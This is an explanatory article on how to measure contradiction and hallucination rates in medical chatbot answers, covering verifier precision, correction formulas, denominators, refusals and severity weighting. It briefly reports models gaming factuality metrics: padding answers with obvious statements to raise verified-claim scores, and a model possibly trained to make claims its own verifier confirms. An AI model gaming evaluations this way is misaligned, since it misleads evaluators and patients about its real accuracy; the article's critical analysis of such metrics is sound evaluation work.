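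Those examples may not follow the strict definition of contradiction. In MedNLI, a common dataset, physicians labelled pairs from patients' histories in hospital notes with all three relations. BioNLI, which uses research abstracts, has only entailment and contradiction. It labels as a contradiction a pair in which a study tests whether the drug sucralfate prevents ulcers in rats and the conclusion is that another substance, tubastatin A, prevents them. But both substances could prevent ulcers, so under the strict definition the conclusion would be unverifiable. A classifier trained on such pairs could inflate a contradiction rate.

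An evaluator using a large language model can put the definition of a contradiction in the prompt. Manes and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the chatbot's answer and a physician's statement, along with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. One example helps GPT-4 distinguish omissions from contradictions by explaining that a list of possible causes of abdominal pain doesn't contradict a statement about appendicitis merely by leaving appendicitis out.

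Another of their examples treats advice to limit sweets to once or twice a week as contradicting the statement that people with diabetes should avoid them. This one is more doubtful, because a patient who eats no sweets would arguably be following both. GPT-4 may well apply this looser standard for contradiction to other cases, so evaluators should publish the whole prompt, including the examples.

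Clinicians can recognise advice that is wrong for a particular patient and judge how serious a conflict is, but their review is slow and expensive. They often score an answer on a scale. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, defines a five-point scale for "reference deviation". Despite the name, a higher score means less deviation.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Consistent with the reference; any additions are appropriate |
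| 4 | Small simplifications or digressions that leave the medical meaning intact |
| 3 | Some imprecise or extra content, but still usable |
| 2 | Misleading, irrelevant, unsupported or conflicting content that could affect how the user interprets the answer |
| 1 | Direct contradiction, reversed meaning or clearly incorrect guidance |

Under the instructions, correct additions should not lower the score, and most omissions count on a separate completeness scale. This separates missing information from conflicting information better than a single accuracy score would.

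A contradiction rate is still difficult to derive from the scale. A score of 2 can mean that the answer conflicts with the reference or merely that it contains unsupported content. Counting only scores of 1 would therefore miss some contradictions, while counting 2s as well would include answers that contradict nothing. Averages can also obscure contradictions, since a mean of 4.6 across ten answers could come from nine perfect answers and one that reverses the guideline. An evaluator who needs a rate should also ask the clinician whether each claim contradicts the reference.

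HealMed mostly used GPT-5.5 to apply the scale, and had medical experts score 45 answers in each of three languages. GPT-5.5's scores were almost the same as the experts' in Thai but about one point lower in Japanese, so changing the verifier can change the result even on the same scale.

### Which text comes first

In natural language inference, a verifier treats one text, the premise, as true and checks whether it implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis. FActScore-style methods use the reference as the premise and each of the chatbot's claims as a hypothesis. Manes and colleagues reversed these roles in K-QA, using the chatbot's whole answer as the premise and each physician statement as a hypothesis.

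The direction of comparison matters when checking whether one statement supports another. "Take no more than 2 grams a day" implies "Do not take 4 grams a day", but the second doesn't imply the first. Direction makes no logical difference to contradiction, which only requires that the two statements cannot both be true, but it does change the list of statements the verifier works through.

An evaluator has to test in both directions to find both omissions and false claims. Hypotheses taken only from the chatbot's answer can't reveal what it left out, while those taken only from the physicians miss false claims on matters they didn't mention, such as the earlier advice to take unlimited paracetamol.

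### K-QA in full

Most of the cost of K-QA went to writing the reference answers. Six physicians spent roughly 400 hours on the 201 answers, or about two hours per answer, and another physician reviewed their work. This cost about $26,000, or about $130 per answer. The writers could consult medical sources but not generative AI.

A separate panel of six physicians needed only about 30 hours to produce the 1,589 statements, about eight per answer. GPT-4 suggested statements, and the physicians corrected or added to 6.86% of them. This checking was worthwhile, since even one of the sample splits in the prompt contained a mistake. It lists emotional stress as a possible cause of abdominal pain, although the answer being split doesn't mention stress.

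Comprehensiveness (Comp) is the share of Must Have statements that the answer implies. The hallucination rate (Hall) covers all the physicians' statements, crucial and supplementary. In its formula, P is the chatbot's answer to a question, S is the set of all physician statements for that question, and the vertical bars mean "the number of".

Hall(P) = |{x in S : P contradicts x}|

Although Manes and colleagues call it a rate, Hall is a count for a single answer.

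One patient asked about Buspar, an anxiety drug, and Zoloft, an antidepressant. The physicians' statements included "Combining Buspar and Zoloft may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome", a potentially fatal reaction to too much serotonin activity. The chatbot answered that "there are no known major interactions" between the drugs. GPT-4, as verifier, took the chatbot's answer as the premise and found that it contradicted the physicians' statement, so Hall was 1. The answer implied none of the Must Have statements, so Comp was 0.

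If the chatbot had refused to answer, Comp would have stayed at 0, but Hall would have fallen to 0 because an empty answer contradicts nothing. Readers therefore need to consider the two measures together.

Manes and colleagues tested 13 configurations of models that are now old. The table shows five of those configurations. "Sample answers" means the prompt included three examples, and "look-up" means the system retrieved medical documents before answering. The last two columns convert the published rates into totals.

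| System | Comp (%) | Published Hall | Contradictions in 201 answers | Share of 1,589 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 31.4 | 56.7 | 114 | 7.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 27.9 | 56 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 23.9 | 48 | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 with sample answers | 67.7 | 25.4 | 51 | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with sample answers and look-up | 62.9 | 15.4 | 31 | 2.0% |

The published Hall figures are contradictions per 100 answers, not percentages. For the best system, 15.4 per 100 answers comes to about 31 contradictions in 201 answers, or 2% of the physicians' 1,589 statements. Manes and colleagues give nearly the same conversion, roughly 30 statements out of 1,500. One answer can contradict several statements, so MedAlpaca's 56.7 does not mean that 56.7% of its answers contained a contradiction. The best system's 2% is a share of the physicians' statements, so it does not mean that 2% of the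 system's own claims were wrong.

The difference matters for the best system because its answers were long, averaging 173 words, compared with 63 for GPT-4 alone and 89 for the physicians. The verifier still checked only about eight physician statements per question, so many of the additional claims probably went unchecked. The system also declined to answer 4% of the questions, which could only help its score. Excluding those questions raises its rate slightly, to 16.1 per 100 answers.

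MedAlpaca did worst on both measures despite its medical training. Manes and colleagues suggest that larger GPT models introduce more hallucinations, but GPT-4 produced fewer contradictions than GPT-3.5 when neither model had sample answers or look-up. It produced more only when both models had one or both of these aids.

The Hall metric gives every contradiction the same weight, so denying a dangerous drug interaction counts no more than contradicting a supplementary detail. Manes and colleagues also give a more general formula that weights each statement separately. An evaluator could use it to count dangerous contradictions more heavily, once clinicians agreed on the weights.

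Three physicians labelled 398 statements from 50 question–answer pairs to test GPT-4 as the verifier. Any two physicians agreed on 83.2% of the statements on average, with a kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority label about as often, on 83.0% of the statements. But contradictions made up only 2% to 7% of the statements for the systems in the table, so this overall agreement is weak evidence of how reliably GPT-4 detected contradictions. GPT-4 was also one of the models under test, which Manes and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results.

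## Checking whether the verifier is right

Most claims in a typical medical answer are correct, so a verifier can agree with physicians about nearly all claims and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags as errors. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 claims and 300 of them are wrong. A verifier that catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 3% of the correct ones would flag 240 wrong claims and 291 correct ones. More than half of its flags would be mistaken, even though it judged about 96% of all claims correctly.

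| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 291 | 531 |
| Accepted | 60 | 9,409 | 9,469 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 10,000 claims, 3% are wrong, but the verifier flags 5.3%, and only 45% of its flags are real errors. It rarely flags a correct claim, but 9,700 of the claims are correct, so its false flags outnumber the errors it catches.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it accepts, here 97%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong, here 45%. The verifier's accuracy is 96.5%, slightly lower than the 97% it would score by accepting every claim.

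Precision depends on how common errors are. If half of the 10,000 claims were wrong, the same verifier would have a precision of 96%. An evaluator who tests a verifier on an even mix of true and false claims can therefore measure a higher precision than the verifier would have on real answers.

### Balanced tests and real answers

*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) tested two models on 20 short statements, mostly about medicines. Three human experts judged ten of the statements true and ten false. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on all 20. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, agreed on 19. It wrongly rejected a statement that the antihistamine chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in babies as young as one month.

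Some of the false statements were easy to spot, such as one that sumatriptan, a migraine drug, treats dizziness and drowsiness. Ten correct and ten false statements are also too few to measure either error rate. A verifier that wrongly flags 3% of correct statements would still accept all ten about three times in four.

Both models did worse on a full chatbot answer. Ryan and colleagues wrote to GPT-4o as a 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin for acne and thinks she may be pregnant. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, and the experts, all pharmacists, wanted her to stop taking it immediately. GPT-4o's answer included advice to stop if a pregnancy test was positive and, elsewhere, advice to stop immediately. It also understated the importance of folic acid.

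The pharmacists rated 13 of the answer's 16 claims true and three mostly true. Each model identified 13 claims and rated them all true. A separate prompt asking for contradictions did not identify the conflicting advice about isotretinoin, and instead produced suggestions such as a more sensitive pregnancy test. Ryan and colleagues report 86% agreement with the pharmacists on this answer, but a verifier that rated all the claims true without checking any of them would have agreed just as often. The automated check is appealing because it is fast. GPT-4o took 42 seconds, while the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average.

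A larger test shows how low precision can fall when errors are as rare as they are in real answers. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, used 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked errors in 224 of 10,174 sentences, or 2.2%. The verifier, GPT-5.4, read ten retrieved passages for each claim and caught 17.0% of the false sentences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 8.4%, which implies a precision of about 5.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore flagged roughly 680 sentences, of which clinicians had marked only about 38 as false.

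On a smaller set in which 86 of 225 sentences contained errors, the same verifier had a precision of 56.4% and a recall of 25.6%. Precision was ten times as high as on the larger set, largely because errors were 17 times as common.

Huang, Dai and colleagues tried several remedies on the smaller set, and none reliably helped. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high left its recall at 25.6%. Replacing the medical collection with live web search lowered recall to between 15% and 17%. Among six verifiers, Mistral Small 3, an older, smaller model, had the highest recall, at 34.9%. But its reasoning was sound at every step for only 64% of the claims, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4, so it probably flagged some claims correctly by luck.

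Web search can lead a verifier to accept a false claim. In one example, a chatbot wrote that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". A clinician marked this as false, because orthostatic hypotension is a fall in blood pressure that may or may not cause dizziness. GPT-5.4 rejected the claim when it read medical reference texts but accepted it when it read web results, partly because a hospital's health page had put the diagnosis in brackets after "Feeling dizzy when standing up".

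Huang, Dai and colleagues conclude that checking claims against retrieved text has fundamental limits in medicine, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They tested none of today's strongest models. They also told the verifier to use only the retrieved passages, so it could not reject a false claim if the search had missed the relevant evidence.

Verifiers seem to do much better when they are given the right passage, so much of the difficulty may lie in finding the evidence. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged whether a cited reference supported a claim, and its verdicts on 200 claim-reference pairs agreed well with those of three medical experts (kappa 0.79). *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) paired each claim with a quotation, and a model's verdicts on 70 of these pairs agreed with those of two annotators at kappas of 0.81 and 0.86.

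### Correcting the flagged rate

An evaluator who knows a verifier's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the flagged rate to the true rate. The flags consist of wrong claims that the verifier caught and correct claims that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

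For the 10,000 claims, this is (0.0531 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0231 / 0.77 = 0.03, which recovers the 3%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, where tests also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge answers. The paper also derives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, which evaluators must estimate from a limited number of human verdicts.

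When errors are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on specificity. In the example, the same flagged rate would give a true rate of 1.7% if specificity were 96%, and 4.2% if it were 98%. Changing the sensitivity by ten points either way only moves the result to 2.7% or 3.4%. The evaluator therefore needs human verdicts on many correct claims. With verdicts on 200 correct and 200 wrong claims, the interval from Lee and colleagues would run from zero to about 6%. With 2,000 correct claims, it would narrow to about one point on either side of 3%.

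The correction formula gives a negative number if the flagged rate is lower than the verifier's false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which concerns AI reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. The classifier in that study had a specificity of 96.8%, so the formula would give a negative number whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of items. Contradiction rates can easily be that low. A corrected rate of zero means that false alarms could account for all the flags, but some answers may still contain errors.

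The formula is also unreliable when its denominator is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the inputs. The denominator is zero for a verifier that flags wrong and correct claims equally often. For GPT-5.4 on the mental health and pregnancy answers, it is only about 0.1, so the formula would multiply an error in the numerator by about ten.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it is risky to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. In a test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judge models were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other.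 A method that used human labels for each model's own answers put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked five models 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. To calibrate GPT-4o, medical students labelled 100 answers, settling disagreements by majority vote. GPT-4o agreed with the students' labels on 94 of them. It marked as correct 95.4% of the answers the students had labelled correct, but also 15.4% of those they had labelled wrong.

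| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-4o | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 48.1% |

The correction widens the gap between these two models from 38.6 to 48.2 points. The correction is worth making in principle, but the 15.4% comes from GPT-4o passing two of 13 wrong answers. If it had passed one, BioMistral's corrected accuracy would be 52.6%, and if it had passed three, 42.5%. All 100 answers came from BioMistral, so there is little reason to trust the correction for Qwen3.

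Liao and colleagues also describe the calibration sample inconsistently. They write that it contained 63 answers that GPT-4o had marked as matching and 37 that it had not, but their results show 85 and 15. Their corrected figures illustrate the method but aren't reliable enough to compare the models.

### The cardiology guideline study

Few studies check every flag by hand. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did so for 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. The guidelines date from 2021 to 2025 and cover heart valve disease, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), diseases of the heart muscle and prevention. A hundred questions describe a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 ask about specific facts such as thresholds. A practising internist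 approved all 160 questions.

GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, then split the answer into claims and compared each general claim with five passages from the guidelines. If it flagged a contradiction, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times. Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times on every question, for 1,920 runs in all.

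GPT-4.1-mini flagged 606 claims on its first pass through the answers. The audit sorted them into four groups.

| Audit result | Meaning | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| Verifier error | The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| Other source | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
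| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%, depending on the search method. It was highest when the software searched only the guideline section that the question came from, which a verifier could not do with an ordinary patient's question. The 606 flags concerned only 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were real errors.

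These precision figures depend on what the evaluator wants to count. A claim that follows an old edition may well contradict the current one, so someone measuring a contradiction rate could reasonably add the 37 version mismatches to the real errors, which would raise the overall precision to 53%.

The classification of the 235 verifier errors is less certain than that of the 284 real errors. The internist reviewed the claims that the audit had provisionally labelled as real errors and moved three of 62 to another group, but Masimov and colleagues don't describe a similar review of the verifier errors. A second model agreed with the original flag in 113 of those 235 cases. If a clinician decided that all 113 were real errors, precision would rise to 66%, still far below the 100% that an evaluator assumes by treating every flag as a real error.

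### What kinds of error the verifier caught

Most of the 59 distinct errors were slightly wrong versions of real recommendations.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a cut-off or dose | 25 | 42.4% |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% |
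| Guideline cited for something it does not contain | 6 | 10.2% |

A verifier has to read closely to catch errors like these, and it can easily wrongly flag a correct claim that words a threshold differently from the guideline. A simple program that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the passage could help.

A single run caught only 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the check three times, since it costs only a few cents more per question. But each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so an error found in one run may have been absent from the others. Single runs therefore caught few errors partly because GPT-5.4 made different mistakes each time, and an evaluator who repeats the check on one fixed answer may gain less. Repeated runs also produce more false alarms.

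These recall figures have a more basic limit, which is that the audit covered only flagged claims. At least one run therefore caught each of the 59 errors in the denominator. If there were other errors that every run missed, true recall is lower than these figures.

### Using a second verifier

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same passages. The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a moderate kappa of 0.505. Two thirds of the claims in this sample were flagged ones, so agreement in ordinary use could be quite different.

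Keeping only the flags that both models supported would leave 383, of which 234 were real errors. This would raise precision from 47% to 61% but discard 50 real errors. A second model is a useful filter, but the two models made the same mistake too often for it to replace a human check. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have been more likely to accept its own errors.

The choice of verifier can matter a great deal. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two models rated 100 biomedical outputs, many chosen because they were difficult. Agreement among the four was low, and one model rarely agreed with either student. In the rheumatology study, the rating model also agreed only weakly with a rheumatologist on guideline adherence.

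### Errors among the accepted claims

To find errors the verifier had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. The sample included all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed and 89 chosen at random from the rest. Three of the 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89, so reviewing disputed claims is a good use of a clinician's time. After weighting the two groups to match their shares of the 300 accepted claims, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

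All five errors were again small deviations. Two answers gave the threshold for a rapid atrial heart rate as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another presented a weaker recommendation as one of the strongest class.

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so a miss rate of 3.2% implies about 452 missed errors, more than the 284 it caught. Together they make about 736 errors in 14,880 claims, or 4.9%. The verifier flagged 4.1% of claims, which is close to that rate only because its 322 false flags nearly offset the errors it missed. Its implied sensitivity is about 39%, though the confidence interval is wide, from 23% to 75%.

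Masimov and colleagues warn that an evaluator who trusted the verifier would overstate the number of detected errors about twofold. They are right, but the evaluator would probably also understate the total number of errors.

### When corrections introduce errors

False alarms do more damage if a chatbot rewrites its answer in response to them. After rewriting, the verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers, of which 49 were errors and 27 were false alarms. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%. In some cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4, told to fix it, replaced it with a wrong one.

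Rewriting helped overall, fully correcting 38 of the 59 distinct errors. Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors the verifier still flagged. If 3.2% of the claims it accepted in final answers were wrong, as in the first drafts, and each answer had about seven accepted claims, about one answer in five would contain a missed error. The confidence interval allows a range from one in 20 to two in five.

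One internist approved the questions, confirmed the real errors and reviewed the accepted claims, so nobody knows how often another clinician would have disagreed. The study covers one specialty, and the answers and verdicts all came from OpenAI models. The measured precision and miss rate may not apply to another verifier or set of questions, but other evaluators can copy the method. Model fees for the entire project were $51.82, so most of the cost of copying it would be the reviewers' time.

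### A minimum protocol

An evaluator who can't afford to audit every flag can still check a sample in four steps.

1. Draw one random sample from the flagged claims and another from the accepted claims, using answers from the chatbot under test.
2. Mix the two samples, hide the verifier's verdicts, and ask at least two clinicians to judge each claim independently against the reference text. A third clinician settles disagreements.
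3. Report the share of flagged claims that were false alarms and the share of accepted claims that were errors, with the counts and a confidence interval for each.
4. Estimate the true rate by adding the errors in the two groups: flagged share × precision + accepted share × miss rate.

For the 10,000 claims at the start, the last step gives 0.0531 × 0.452 + 0.9469 × 0.0063 = 0.03. The correction formula gives the same result, but with this procedure the evaluator doesn't have to take a sensitivity or specificity from another study. Repeating the procedure for each chatbot avoids the problem that Fiedler found with shared error rates.

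The reviewers need medical training and a clear question to answer. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), which tested a method of editing doctors' messages, two machine learning scientists confirmed 83.6% of the facts that an automated check had flagged as added. They could compare two texts, but a clinician would be more likely to notice that two differently worded doses are equivalent. The internist in the cardiology study judged whether accepted claims were clinically correct, but an evaluator who plans to report a contradiction rate should ask reviewers whether the claims contradict the reference text.

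The sample of accepted claims has to be large because errors in it are rare. If clinicians find no errors in 300 accepted claims, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 95 missed errors among the 9,469 accepted claims in the example. Estimating sensitivity directly is even harder. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors labelled 129 facts, a third settled disagreements, and only 19 facts contradicted the source. If a verifier caught 15 of those 19, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 57% to 91%.

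## Turning verdicts into a contradiction rate

Two evaluators can start from identical verdicts and publish contradiction rates more than ten times apart. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, with 20 claims in each answer, and a verifier that makes no mistakes marks 1,540 of the 2,000 claims as supported, 400 as unverifiable and 60 as contradicted. If the 60 contradictions fall in 38 of the answers, the rate is 3% when counted by claim and 38% when counted by answer.

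| What the evaluator reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims, out of all claims | 60 ÷ 2,000 | 3.0% |
| Contradicted claims, out of those the reference covers | 60 ÷ 1,600 | 3.8% |
| Contradicted or unverifiable claims, out of all claims | 460 ÷ 2,000 | 23% |
| Answers with at least one contradiction | 38 ÷ 100 | 38% |
| Contradictions per 100 answers | 60 | 60 |

All five figures are correct. A patient who asks one question would probably care most about the 38%, the chance that the answer contains a contradiction. The last row is closest to the K-QA rate.

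### Claims or answers

A long answer has more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 54%. The other 46% of answers contain at least one error:

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − claim error rate)^(claims per answer)

Errors in real answers often cluster. For example, a chatbot that mistakes one drug for another may write several false claims in a row. At a given claim rate, clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error. If 100 answers contain 60 wrong claims, that share could range from 3%, if the errors fill three answers that are wrong throughout, to 60%, if no answer has more than one.

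Both patterns appear in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which tested legal question-answering systems and counted a claim as an error if the reference contradicted it or didn't support it. A system using GPT-4 averaged 13.5 claims per answer on EU data protection law, and about 3% of its claims were errors. The formula predicts that about a third of its answers would contain an error, and 30.9% did. A system using the much smaller Llama3-8B averaged 6.1 claims per answer on civil law, and about 15% of its claims were errors. The formula predicts that 63% of its answers would contain an error, but only 45.8% did, because most of the faulty answers contained two or more errors.

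Das and colleagues reported a claim rate of 17.9% for the Llama system, apparently by calculating a rate for each answer and averaging them. Under that method, an error in a short answer counts for more than an error in a long one.

The two kinds of rate can also rank models differently. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of older models, o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with a major error (22.0% against 20.6%).

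### Unverifiable claims

An evaluator can leave unverifiable claims in the denominator, drop them, or count them as errors. Dropping them limits the rate to topics the reference covers, and counting them as errors penalises correct statements that the reference omits. Leaving them in the denominator makes the rate lower when the reference covers less. If the reference in the example covered only half as much, the verifier would find roughly 30 contradictions instead of 60, and the chatbot's contradiction rate would fall by about half with no change in its answers.

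The simplest solution is to publish the contradicted and unverifiable shares separately, so that readers can combine them as they wish. Separate shares also let readers check that a rate counting only contradictions is no higher than one that also counts unverifiable claims. Some of the figures from Das and colleagues fail this check. For a GPT-5 system on civil law, they report contradictions in 16.6% of answers, but contradicted or unsupported claims in only 8.3%. The two figures can't come from the same verdicts, so the paper's contradiction-only rates are hard to trust.

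### Severity

Suppose chatbot A makes ten mild contradictions, and chatbot B makes four mild ones and a severe one, such as a dangerous dose. Without weighting, B does better, with five contradictions to A's ten. If a severe contradiction counts as four mild ones, B still does better, with 8 points to A's 10. If it counts as nine, B does worse, with 13 points.

No set of weights is objectively correct, so an evaluator should test whether changing them changes the conclusion. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared methods for deciding which AI answers to questions about medical images are reliable enough to use, first with harm weights of 1, 2 and 4 and then with 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, but on one dataset the steeper weights roughly halved the share of the work that the AI systems could handle within a 20% error limit. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which scores AI checks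 of cancer treatment recommendations, also found a stable ranking, though it changed each weight by only 0.05 and its largest weight was 0.30.

Researchers also have to decide which errors are severe. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate the possible actions in each of 100 clinical cases. They counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed, and otherwise gave it a lower grade. This guards against one unusually cautious physician, but it may undercount severe errors on which physicians reasonably differ.

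A weighted rate is no longer a proportion, so the evaluator should also publish the number of contradictions at each grade. Readers should also check whether a risk score measures errors. The score in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rises when a medical answer contains risky language, such as a change of dose, whether or not the advice is correct.

### Refusals

A refusal contains no claims, so it has no direct effect on a per-claim rate. It does lower a per-answer rate if the evaluator includes refusals in the denominator.

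The choice of denominator reversed one model's ranking in a study of software advice. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, at 5.02%, but the lowest per response, at 2.15%. Its per-response rate was low mainly because it refused, or returned no usable code, for 31.51% of the prompts. Without those responses, the rate would be 3.1%, the third highest of the five.

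Refusals can also give two models with the same accuracy very different hallucination rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a general knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.80% of the questions correctly. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

Some denominators make refusals harder still to interpret. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health assistants, divides a model's confident wrong answers by all its incorrect responses, including refusals. A model that gave two confident wrong answers in 100 and never refused would score 100%. One that gave 20 confident wrong answers and wrongly refused another 20 questions would score 50%, which looks better even though it gave ten times as many wrong answers.

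Reporting three shares that add up to 100% is clearer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* does this for two older models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A refusal can be harmful. Wu and colleagues found that an adviser who recommended nothing would create potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for individual AI models. Doctors had referred these cases to specialists, so inaction was probably riskier than it would be for an ordinary patient question. A patient whom a chatbot turns away may also ask a doctor instead. But an evaluator shouldn't treat a refusal as safe without checking what the patient needed to know.

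### Length and padding

If an answer has 20 claims and one is wrong, its claim error rate is 5%. Adding 20 safe statements, such as "Paracetamol is a painkiller", halves the rate to 2.5%, although the false claim is still there. This padding doesn't change the per-answer rate, but adding substantive detail tends to raise it, because each new claim is another chance of an error.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that padding can easily inflate a score. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could have more than 80% of their claims verified while conveying little knowledge. One prompt asked for a self-evident fact about a footballer, repeated in different words. To counter this, *CORE* filters claims before verification, dropping any that another claim already implies and giving more weight to those a reader could not have guessed. In medicine, this weighting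 needs care, because advice to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain is easy to guess but still essential.

Length also affects scores on tests that grade answers against a list of criteria, because a longer answer can meet more criteria. For HealthBench and its variants, OpenAI therefore subtracts points when length is above 2,000 characters and adds points when it is below that. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the penalty on HealthBench Hard as 3.92 points per 500 characters.

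Adjusting for answer length can change which model comes out ahead. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the medical model KMed-31B an adjusted score of 25.25 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed leads by about three points. An evaluator measuring contradictions could fit a similar adjustment, but it is easier to report the average number of claims per answer alongside the claim rate and the answer rate.

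### HealthBench-Hallu

HealthBench-Hallu, a test that involves most of these choices, checks the facts in models' answers to HealthBench questions. The Chinese company Baichuan introduced it in February 2026 in *Baichuan-M3*, its report on a medical model of the same name.

GPT-5 first splits each answer into self-contained claims, leaving out vague fragments and repeats. A search agent then looks up each claim in medical sources such as clinical guidelines until it judges that it has enough evidence, and marks the claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. These labels roughly correspond to supported, contradicted and unverifiable, and the pages the agent finds serve as the reference text.

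A refuted claim counts 1, an uncertain claim 0.5 and a supported claim 0:

weighted rate = (refuted claims + 0.5 × uncertain claims) ÷ all claims

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published shares.

| Model | Refuted | Uncertain | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-High | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 without factuality training | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
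| Baichuan-M2, its predecessor | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |

GPT-5.2 has the lower rate of refuted claims, but Baichuan-M3 has the lower weighted rate whenever an uncertain claim counts for more than about 0.11 of a refuted one. The refuted column is the one that measures contradiction, and the gap there is only 0.08 percentage points. Baichuan gives no confidence interval for that gap. Even with all 5,000 HealthBench conversations, 47 claims per answer and fully independent errors, an unpaired comparison would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

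The lead on uncertain claims is larger, but Baichuan designed the test and trained its model with a faster version of the test's verification system. That training penalised uncertain claims as heavily as refuted ones. The model may therefore have learned to make claims that this verifier can confirm, which would not necessarily make it more accurate. Testing with an independent verifier could show how much of the lead remains.

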